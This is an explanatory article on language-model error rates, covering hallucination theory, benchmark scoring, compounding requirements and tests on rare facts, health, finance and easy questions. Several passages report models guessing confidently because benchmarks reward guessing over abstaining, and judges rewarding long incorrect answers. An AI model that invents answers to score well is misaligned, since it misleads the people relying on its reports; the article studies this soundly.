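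Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies, and again the models hallucinated more when the data contained more one-off facts. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in one model by about 40%, although the share of one-off facts stayed the same. All four models belong to the T5 and GPT-2 families from around 2019, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't give an error rate for current chatbots. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) nevertheless concludes from the theorem that a developer could estimate a model's hallucination rate from simple counts in its training data, if the model is well enough calibrated.

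So theory predicts more errors on obscure birthdays than on capital cities, which appear often in training text. But it doesn't rule out errors on well-documented facts. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, yet Kalai and colleagues note that models have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest this is because a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. And if the training text often repeats a misconception, the model may learn it.

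*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) examines how limited memory leads to errors. It assumes that the training data are perfect, the set of facts is finite, and the model may reject any claim it hasn't seen, so limited memory is the model's only problem. If the model has to recognise every stored fact and may wrongly accept a share ε of false claims, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false claims takes 6.6 bits per fact and accepting 0.1% takes 10. Every further halving takes another bit, so the memory needed keeps growing as the share of errors approaches zero.

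Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training objective, the best use of limited memory is to assign high confidence to every fact and equally high confidence to some falsehoods, rather than to drop facts or become less confident in them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones trained on real ISBNs, the book numbers from the library example. Such a model's confidence doesn't distinguish these falsehoods from facts. Letting the model look facts up in an outside source removes the memory limit for facts that the source contains.

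### Scoring that rewards guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. The second stage of training could likewise teach a model to abstain when it is unsure.

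The usual scoring discourages models from abstaining. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chat requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

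They also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and did not answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although its error rate over all questions is more than three times that of GPT-5-mini.

Prompting GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time raised its accuracy to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7% on the same questions. The reported error rate on rare facts therefore depends heavily on how readily a model guesses, and developers choose their models partly by scores that favour guessing.

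### Many requirements or steps

Suppose the librarian attaches eight conditions to the database prompt and the model meets each of them 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the model meets all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the error rate is 34% if a response has to satisfy every condition. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of eight reasoning steps, and to a biography that counts as an error if it contains a single falsehood. If each biography makes thirty claims that are each 99% reliable, 26% of biographies contain at least one falsehood.

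But the failures are rarely independent, and the 95% figure alone is compatible with any error rate from 5% to 40%. The rate is 5% if all the failures coincide, for example because the model sometimes misreads the whole request, and 40% if no two coincide. Conflicting conditions push the rate towards 40%, as when a librarian wants a very short script with full documentation and the model meets one condition by failing the other.

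Uneven difficulty across prompts also affects how often a model satisfies every condition. Suppose the model meets 99% of the conditions in half of the prompts and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model satisfies all eight conditions 70% of the time instead of 66%, because more of the failures occur in the same prompts.

The probability that a whole chain of steps succeeds is the product of each step's success rate when everything before it was correct. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates instead will overestimate how often the chain fails. An early mistake often ruins later steps and lowers their measured success rates, so this calculation counts the same failure more than once.

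Models can also go back and correct themselves. Let *p* be the chance of meeting a condition at first, *c* the share of failures that a check repairs, and *b* the share of sound parts that it spoils. After the check, the chance of meeting the condition is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c. For p = 95%, and again assuming independence, this gives:

| The check | One condition met | All eight met |
|---|---|---|
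| None | 95% | 66% |
| Repairs 80% of failures, spoils nothing | 99% | 92% |
| Repairs 80% of failures, spoils 2% of sound parts | 97.1% | 79% |
| Repairs 20% of failures, spoils 2% of sound parts | 94.1% | 61% |

Checking an answer with an unreliable method can produce more errors than not checking it at all. A model should therefore make fewer errors on programming tasks, where it can run its code and see the error message, than on essays, where it can only reread its own argument.

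Extra steps can prevent errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model handles text in fragments such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so it had no direct view of the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out one letter at a time and got the right answer, 1. This procedure has many more steps, but each is so easy that the whole is more reliable. The paper classes V3's error as a poor representation of the problem, which is a different fault from missing knowledge.

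### Feedback during training

Checking a sudoku solution is much faster than finding one. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that such differences explain much about which tasks AI masters. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality.

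The underlying reason is that a model can practise a checkable task an enormous number of times during training, and after each attempt the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued similarly in November 2025 that a model can practise a task only if it can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently and have each attempt rewarded automatically.

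The library's database script satisfies most of these conditions if the question is whether it builds the tables. It fails the speed condition if the question is whether the structure will still suit the library in five years. People don't even agree on what a good answer to the question about fines would be. If the argument is right, code that has to pass tests should contain fewer errors than design decisions or subjective analysis. This agrees with the common view, except that the argument attributes the difference to how hard the work is to check and not to creativity. Wei's own examples include a novel diet, which anyone can invent in a minute but which takes years of study to verify.

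How easy a task is to verify depends partly on how much work has already gone into preparing a way to check it. An answer key makes solutions to a mathematics competition easier to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as he also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify are less likely to become popular, so there are few well-known ones that models could have failed. The law also concerns how easily models can be trained on a task, and a model can do well on some tasks it has never practised with automatic feedback. In a 2026 interview, Karpathy added a second factor, the attention that developers give to a task in training. Models may remain unreliable at a fully checkable task, such as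 choosing the right SIP2 message for a library's self-checkout machine, if no developer has trained them for it.

The argument also applies differently to facts and skills. A computer can check a birthday against a list as easily as it can run a test on a program. But practice at writing programs helps a model write new ones, while learning a million birthdays does not help it predict another. Practice can add particular facts to a model's memory and teach it when to abstain, but it cannot teach the model a fact that appears in none of its data.

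Developers can try to extend practice to open-ended work by using rubrics or model judges to supply the reward. How well this works depends on the judge. On average, a good response earns 1 − a − m more reward than a bad one, where *a* and *m* are again the judge's false-alarm and miss rates. This difference is 0.85 for the factual grader in the earlier example and 0.45 for the creative one. With the creative grader, it takes about ten times as many graded responses to tell good responses from bad with the same statistical confidence.

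More grading can average out a judge's random mistakes, but the model will still learn any consistent bias. If a judge favours long answers, a model trained on its grades will write long answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that model judges have marked long, incorrect responses as correct even in mathematics. Training for high marks under WildBench's instructions could similarly teach a model to invent an answer rather than say "I don't know".

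The 2026 studies of model judges suggest that this approach should narrow the gap for only some kinds of open-ended work. Where experts can write down what a good answer contains, as in *LexRubric* and *BLUEX v2*, judges agreed with humans often enough to give a usable signal. But a model's ratings of surprise in short stories had almost no relation to human ratings, so training on them would teach almost nothing about what surprises people. These studies tested the graders, not models trained on their grades, so they indicate how much a model could learn from the feedback but not how low its error rate would go.

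### Missing context

The mathematics in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cannot cover errors that don't show in the prompt or the response because the right answer depends on something only the user knows. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones.

The same problem arises with the library's database, where the model has to decide whether to keep a record of past loans. Suppose that 60% of libraries want one and 40% would rather protect their readers' privacy. A model that always picks the more popular option will be wrong for 40% of libraries, however capable it is. With three independent choices like this, it will get at least one wrong for 78% of them. The model can learn rare facts from more training data, but not what this particular librarian wants.

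The model could ask. If the wrong choice would mean three hours of rework for the librarian, a 40% risk amounts to 72 minutes of rework on average, which easily justifies a two-minute question. Asking what the user means by "ISBN" would be annoying. So a good assistant should ask about designs more often than about common facts, but accuracy scoring gives no credit for asking or abstaining.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, without naming the field. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context. The example shows a rare subject and missing context together causing errors, though three replies to one question are little evidence of how common this is.

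Missing context also explains how adding requirements to a prompt can both raise and lower the error rate. Take a librarian with eight needs. The model meets each one 95% of the time if the prompt states it and guesses it correctly 60% of the time if not. With independent failures, the error rates are:

| Needs stated in the prompt | Responses that miss a stated need | Responses that miss any need |
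|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 98% |
| 4 of 8 | 19% | 89% |
| 8 of 8 | 34% | 34% |

A grader who has only the prompt will conclude that detailed requests cause more errors, but the librarian, who knows all eight needs, will find that detailed requests prevent errors. The 60% figure is invented, and some needs are so obvious that a model would nearly always guess them. Even so, detailed requests prevent errors whenever stating a need makes the model more likely to meet it.

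### Many acceptable answers

Open-ended tasks also have the advantage of allowing many valid responses. A blind guess at someone's birthday almost always fails because only one of 365 answers is right, but a great many birthday poems would please the person who asked for one. The first formula above accounts for this by subtracting |𝒱|/|ℰ|, the ratio of valid responses to errors, from the minimum error rate. Once there are as many valid responses as errors, the formula no longer guarantees any errors, though the actual error rate may still be high.

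How error-prone a task is should depend on the share of plausible responses that are acceptable, not on the number of acceptable responses. Infinitely many programs would work for the library's database, but changing one character at random will break most of them, so programming can be open-ended and still easy to get wrong. A poem is usually still acceptable after one word is changed.

*Innovation* (2026) derives a minimum hallucination rate from the share of a model's statements that were not in its training data. If a share *u* of its statements is new, and every new statement has the same small chance of being true, the expected share of false statements is at least u(1 − K/|U|), where |U| is the number of possible new statements and K is the most that could be true. For example, if 30% of a model's statements are new and at most one in 100 possible new statements is true, at least 29.7%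 of its output will be false on average. The assumption of equal chances suits arbitrary facts such as names and dates, but not new statements that follow by logic or arithmetic from known ones. The result doesn't matter for fiction, because nobody expects the statements to be true.

A model can lower its error rate on creative work by taking no risks. Theoretical work cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. For example, a model that writes the same competent birthday poem for everybody makes no errors if the poem only has to scan and mention the right name, but it may fail nearly every time after the first if the poem must also be original.

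Theory therefore gives no reason to expect errors to rise steadily with creativity. A limerick about a cat needs no rare facts, has few requirements and depends on little that the user left out, so a model should seldom fail at it unless the standard is high. A eulogy for a retired local librarian is also creative writing, but it needs names and dates that may appear in one obituary or nowhere, it has to suit a family the model knows nothing about, and a single invented anecdote could spoil it.

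## Controlled tests with facts: common, rare and specialised

The ISBN and SIP2 questions from the library example have the same form but differ in how rare the answer is. Since 2023, researchers have run the same kind of comparison on thousands of facts.

### Popularity and accuracy

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues built a test called PopQA from 16 question templates, such as "Who was the director of...?". They filled the templates with about 14,000 subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Questions about famous and obscure films thus had the same wording. For nearly every template, models answered more accurately when the subject was more popular. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects and hardly improved on obscure ones.

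In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. This count reflects what a model trained on more directly than page views, which measure what people read. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and public training data, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

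Rare facts might also be harder in some other way, so Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that rarity itself causes errors. They also tested people on questions taken from Google searches, giving them a Wikipedia page to read. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so the rare facts were not especially hard for people who had the right page.

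### What newer models changed

Those studies used models from 2022 or earlier, and later models know many more obscure facts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly answered 38% of the short questions in SimpleQA, the set that Kalai and colleagues used, even though its writers tried to find questions that GPT-4 would get wrong.

In 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions. They removed near-duplicates, corrected faulty reference answers and evened out the topics. In November 2025 Google reported scores of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. They also don't show how often a model errs on everyday facts, because the original question writers were looking for hard ones.

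AA-Omniscience covers specialised knowledge more directly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, launched it with 6,000 questions in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory. They gain a point for a right answer, lose a point for a wrong one and score zero if they abstain.

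The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, and therefore measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know. To get an error rate over all questions, multiply it by the share of questions that the model did not get right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Over all questions, that works out as follows:

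| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, so its error rate over all questions can't have been above 26%. It gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, although *AA-Omniscience* places it among the models with less knowledge.

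By March 2026, the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard had risen to 56%, achieved by Gemini 3 Pro, which still did not answer 44% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55% and Gemini 3 Flash 54%. The test has since moved to version 1.1 (Raschka, *aa intelligence index*), and scores on the two versions may not be comparable.

No model led in all six domains at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law and software engineering, despite lower overall accuracy than Grok 4 and GPT-5. These rankings are useful for choosing a model for legal work, but they don't show whether models make more errors in law than in health. Error rates by domain wouldn't show this either, unless the question writers had chosen equally obscure facts in each domain.

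### Searching for gaps in knowledge

PopQA samples facts across the whole range of popularity. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, instead went looking for errors. They used English Wikipedia, which has 7.1 million pages and 28.8 million paragraphs in their copy, far too many to test one by one. Their method, stochastic error ascent, exploits the fact that a model that fails on one paragraph often fails on similar ones. It works like this:

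1. Pick 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, making 25 per paragraph. The rephrasing guards against errors that depend on one accidental wording.
2. Put the questions to the model under test. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, mark the paragraph as a "source error".
3. Find pages whose summaries resemble the source errors in meaning, then the most similar paragraphs on those pages. Draw 40 of these paragraphs for the next round.
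4. Link each source error to the later errors it led to. If the paragraphs reached from it have an average error rate below 50%, stop searching from there.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions. Eight models had an average error rate of 38% on questions from this search and 30% on an equal number from AutoBencher, an earlier automatic method for building hard tests. When Song and colleagues instead drew random paragraphs in every round, the error rate barely rose. The gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore clustered, and a user who finds one error about a minor composer has reason to check the model's answers about others.

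Many of the clusters were in non-technical fields. Errors by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts, and many of DeepSeek-R1's were in history. Other clusters were in health and the natural sciences, where DeepSeek-V3's errors overlapped with those of two other models. Using a language model to summarise two of the clusters, one in culture and one in health and science, the team found problems with dates and chronology in both.

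These locations are only a rough guide. The team identified them from a two-dimensional plot without a clustering algorithm, and the search keeps returning to areas where it has already found errors. A category with many articles may also collect more errors without having a higher error rate. The questions seem sound, since five students checked 1,000 of them against the source paragraphs and found every answer there. But the 38% error rate is for material similar to what a model had already got wrong, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

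### Women's health

Selection matters even more in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), because it includes only questions that at least one of the tested models had already failed. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and report a failure rate of about 60%.

Seventeen experts, mostly physicians, pharmacists and medical researchers, wrote 345 questions over six weeks. Each question went to one randomly assigned model, and the experts submitted 143 of the responses as failures. An internal review then removed duplicates, questions that were not specific to women, and cases where the response was not factually wrong or the error had little clinical relevance. The 96 remaining questions became the benchmark, and all 13 models answered them.

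The first round therefore gives an error rate of 28% after the review, or 41% counting every failure the experts submitted. Either figure is a better guide than 60% to what a user might encounter, though both may be somewhat high because the experts were looking for flaws.

The 60% failure rate may be too low for the 96 questions themselves. A single grader with a PhD in clinical sciences assessed the second round, and could fail a response only if it contained the exact error that the experts had found in the first round. A response that avoided that error but recommended a dangerous dose of something else would pass.

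This rule also affects what the failure rates by error type mean. They range from 49.5% for missing critical information to 76.3% for incorrect treatment advice, with outdated guidelines at 69.2%. The highest figure means that on the 13 questions where a model had first given incorrect treatment advice, 76.3% of responses repeated the mistake. It doesn't mean that bad advice is more common than omissions, which are the subject of more questions (16). Each type has between 4 and 17 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the spread.

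One published case suggests that some errors have little to do with missing facts. An expert described a patient with severe fluid in the lungs, mentioned that an ultrasound device had picked up "two heart tones", a hint that she was pregnant, and asked which ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, to give her. The response recommended enalaprilat, with doses. It listed pregnancy among the reasons to avoid the drug but failed to apply that warning to this patient, whose fetus the drug could harm.

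### Personal finance

In September 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms and so could benefit if people trusted general-purpose chatbots less.

Saturn's specialists put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, savings and similar topics to 18 models, five times each. The summary published with Saturn's report gives no method for choosing the questions, so they may not match what the public usually asks. The British consumer organisation Which? tested five AI tools with only 15 questions, but it picked them from search trends, so they have some connection to what people want to know.

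*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports an average failure rate of 46% on the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. Hard questions had several parts, with interacting tax rules and precise figures. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* reports the rate for free models on the hardest questions.

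| Models | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best performer | 39% | 67% |

The grading standard explains much of this. To pass, a response had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so small chances of missing each one add up, as with the librarian's eight conditions. A model that gets each point right 88% of the time, independently, will fail 47% of questions with five required points, which is close to Saturn's figure for easy questions, and 89% of questions with 17. These numbers of points are invented, but this effect alone could produce the gap between easy and hard questions.

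Most failures were omissions. Incomplete answers made up 37.1% of them, and answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up another 18.4%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. If each failure has only one label, about 32% of all responses failed by leaving something out, about 3.5% failed by inventing a rule, and at most 25% failed for any reason other than an omission. The 57% failure rate therefore overstates how often responses were wrong rather than incomplete. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026), a press release about a separate benchmark made with the testing company Vals AI, also emphasises missing details.

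Omissions can still do harm, and some of the false statements were serious. According to Actuarial Post, an error by Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax could have cost a saver £17,500. Another response contained a made-up rule that graduates could stop repaying student loans when they moved abroad. Some responses included the very common advice to pay off the highest-interest debts first, which is dangerous for somebody who is behind on rent or council tax and could face eviction or bailiffs.

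### Rare or technical?

Models might get specialised questions wrong because the questions are technical, or only because their subjects are rare in the training text. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to test common and rare facts about both technical and non-technical subjects. The formula for sulphuric acid is technical but common, while the winner of a village flower show in 1953 is rare but takes no specialist knowledge to understand. If rarity were the whole explanation, models would usually get the formula right and the winner wrong.

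None of these studies has all four groups, but for short factual questions the evidence favours rarity over specialisation as the explanation for errors. In the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, deleting documents lowered accuracy on general trivia questions. The clusters of errors about art and history and GPT-3.5's record on rarely viewed Stack Overflow questions also support this explanation.

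The health benchmark offers a weaker comparison. Combining the results that Gruber and colleagues list for all 13 models gives a failure rate of 61% on questions in a patient's voice and 57% on those in a clinician's, so clinical language doesn't seem to have raised the failure rate. However, the team kept only questions that had already caused a failure, which would tend to bring the two rates together even if models generally fail more often on clinicians' questions.

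The rarity of facts explains much less about errors in professional advice. The response about enalaprilat included the fact it needed, and advice to pay off high-interest debt first is common. The errors of application in *KLEAR* were of the same kind. A specialised task often requires noticing which facts matter in a particular case and including all of them, and a model can fail at that however common the facts are.

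### What web search adds

If a model fails because it never learned a fact, letting it look the fact up should help. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o alone. Search removed more than four-fifths of the failures. This is close to a best case for search. Each SimpleQA answer had to be supported by web sources, so a page with the answer almost always exists.

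Search can also introduce errors. When Mallen and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a retrieved Wikipedia passage for each PopQA question, accuracy rose from about 34% to 41%. The passage corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions but led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one on 10%, usually because the search had returned the wrong passage. Retrieving passages only for less popular subjects worked better, reaching 46.5% accuracy in the best version. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a much smaller model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it.

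Current models can decide when to search, so it is important that they recognise gaps in their knowledge. A model that confidently answers from memory may never run the search that would have corrected it. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which recall fewer facts but also guess less often, may suit tasks where search is optional.

The gains from search look smaller in specialised work. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) used about 200 legal questions to test commercial research tools that search databases of cases and statutes. Two of the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to about 17% of the questions and a third did so for about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without search. The models behind those tools date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at reading what they find. But the answer to a legal question may depend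 on whether a case applies or whether a later court overturned it, and a tool can't settle either just by finding the judgment.

Saturn's breakdown gives a rough idea of how much search could improve financial advice. If search eliminated every invented rule and all outdated guidance, the failure rate would fall from 57% to about 52%. If it also supplied every missing figure, limit and deadline, the rate would fall to about 42%. Avoiding the remaining failures would depend on whether the model works out what each person needs to know.

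## Controlled tests with easy questions: errors where people make few

Most people would also struggle with obscure facts and the details of pension tax. Questions that almost anyone can answer without training or a reference book are therefore a better test of whether simple prompts are safe from error. Models fail some of these questions, but the error rates are easy to misread because researchers often choose questions that models have already got wrong.

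### An exam built from failures

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as sorting a list, counting objects and reading a chart. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the set in four stages:

1. They wrote 321 questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a model to miss.
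2. They wrote four variants of each question, changing names, order or layout but not the logic. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model, from a panel now enlarged to seven. This left 315 families of five prompts.
3. Four people tried each original question without calculators, web search or AI. The researchers dropped the 64 families whose original question fewer than three people got right.
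4. An audit removed another 115 families for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. The researchers then cut one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four.

They put each prompt six times to 18 models, none of which had been on the panel. The models had no tools. From the six responses, the researchers estimated how often a model would fail at least once if it had four tries at each of a family's four prompts, or 16 in all:

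| Model | Failures on a single try | Families with at least one failure in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 81.4% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but answered a whole family of prompts without a mistake only 86% of the time on average. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from prompts a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

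People also answered wrongly 9.2% of the time on the 136 original questions that the researchers kept, a higher error rate than any of the top 12 models had on a single try. That figure understates human error because the researchers had dropped the questions people found hardest. On all 315 original questions, people were wrong 19.7% of the time, nearly always because of their own slips rather than a faulty question. For example, three out of four people added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

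Nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 tries. Someone with a 90.8% chance of success on each independent try would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, so the models' 86% is not evidence that they are less reliable than people.

### What choosing questions by past failure does

Suppose a model always answers 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions correctly and gets each of the other 500 wrong on a fifth of its tries. Its overall error rate is 1%. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong at least once in four tries, about 295 will remain, and the model's error rate on new tries at those questions will be 20%.

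This inflation happens only if some questions are persistently harder than others. If the model had a 1% chance of failing each of the 10,000 questions, the same filter would keep about 394, but the error rate on a fresh try would still be 1%. The filter inflates a new model's error rate only if that model shares some weaknesses with the models on the panel.

The models in *Humanity's First Exam* seem to share weak spots. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three prompts. The top models' 2% to 4% error rate therefore probably overstates how often they err on ordinary easy questions. Measuring the size of the overstatement would require a count of the easy questions that the filter excluded.

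Expert tests can have the same bias. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of academic knowledge, and its makers rejected any question that an AI could answer correctly at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). Comparing scores on the two exams therefore can't show whether models err more on hard questions than on easy ones.

### Mistakes in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the failed cases, the model was off by one or had a single element wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

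The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of the prompts include an image. But prompts with images were also harder for the models. The nine best models made no mistakes on 83% to 97% of the text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images.

Extra reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency on mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model can recheck a list it has sorted by working through it again, but more reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

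*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far wider gap on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1% correct, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%. These models are older than the leaders in *Humanity's First Exam*, and 85 problems is a small sample, but neither fact could explain a gap that large. How easy people find some visual tasks is almost no help in predicting whether a model will succeed at them.

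### Everyday choices and short puzzles

Text-only questions can also catch models out. Suppose somebody wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used GPT to write 500 two-option questions with traps like this one, and put them to four models without web search. The error rates were:

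- 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 8.8% for GPT-5.2
- 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode

The four models had an average error rate of 16%. At least one of them erred on 211 of the questions, or 42%, but that isn't the error rate of any single model. The questions were meant to tempt models into errors, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests in general. Some of the questions are "everyday" only in a loose sense, such as whether to tow a trailer to an inspection pad where a tester will check its breakaway switch.

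A second test by the same team suggests that models often err even when they can recall the relevant fact. A model had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description containing one decisive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting chose wrongly on 23.9% of 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it correctly answered two separate questions about the decisive fact. Its error rate fell to 6.2% with more reasoning, and to 0.2% at the low setting when the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

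Hu and colleagues argue that a common association in the training text, such as between short distances and walking, can outweigh the detail that matters. They didn't measure how common these associations were, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also fit the 8% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* where a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

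Models sometimes err on simple questions that contain no trap. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), Hergert, Berend and colleagues asked seven open models whether a short list contains a given item, as in "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?" They used 22 sets of four items and varied the wording and order to produce more than 60 million prompts. Error rates averaged 1.4% and ranged from 0.1% for Qwen2.5-32B to 5.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model.

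Changing the order of a list sometimes changed the answer. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" does not contain "East", but got the same question wrong for "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". The models tested are older, and they had to answer in one word, so they couldn't work through the list first.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found much larger swings in accuracy with this puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Models reliably answered simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are, so arithmetic wasn't the problem. Reasoning models such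 as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but their accuracy still varied sharply between versions of the puzzle.

The average error rate for easy questions is a poor guide to any particular question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions, eight models answered ten questions correctly every time and three questions wrongly every time. One category included questions of both kinds.

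### Whether any level of difficulty is free of errors

The best-known study of this problem appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of them from 2023. The five tasks were:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
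- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as shortening the talks in a conference agenda and moving the later ones forward

The team worded each question in 15 ways and rated its difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail. The ratings combined a survey of people's expectations with features such as the number of letters in an anagram.

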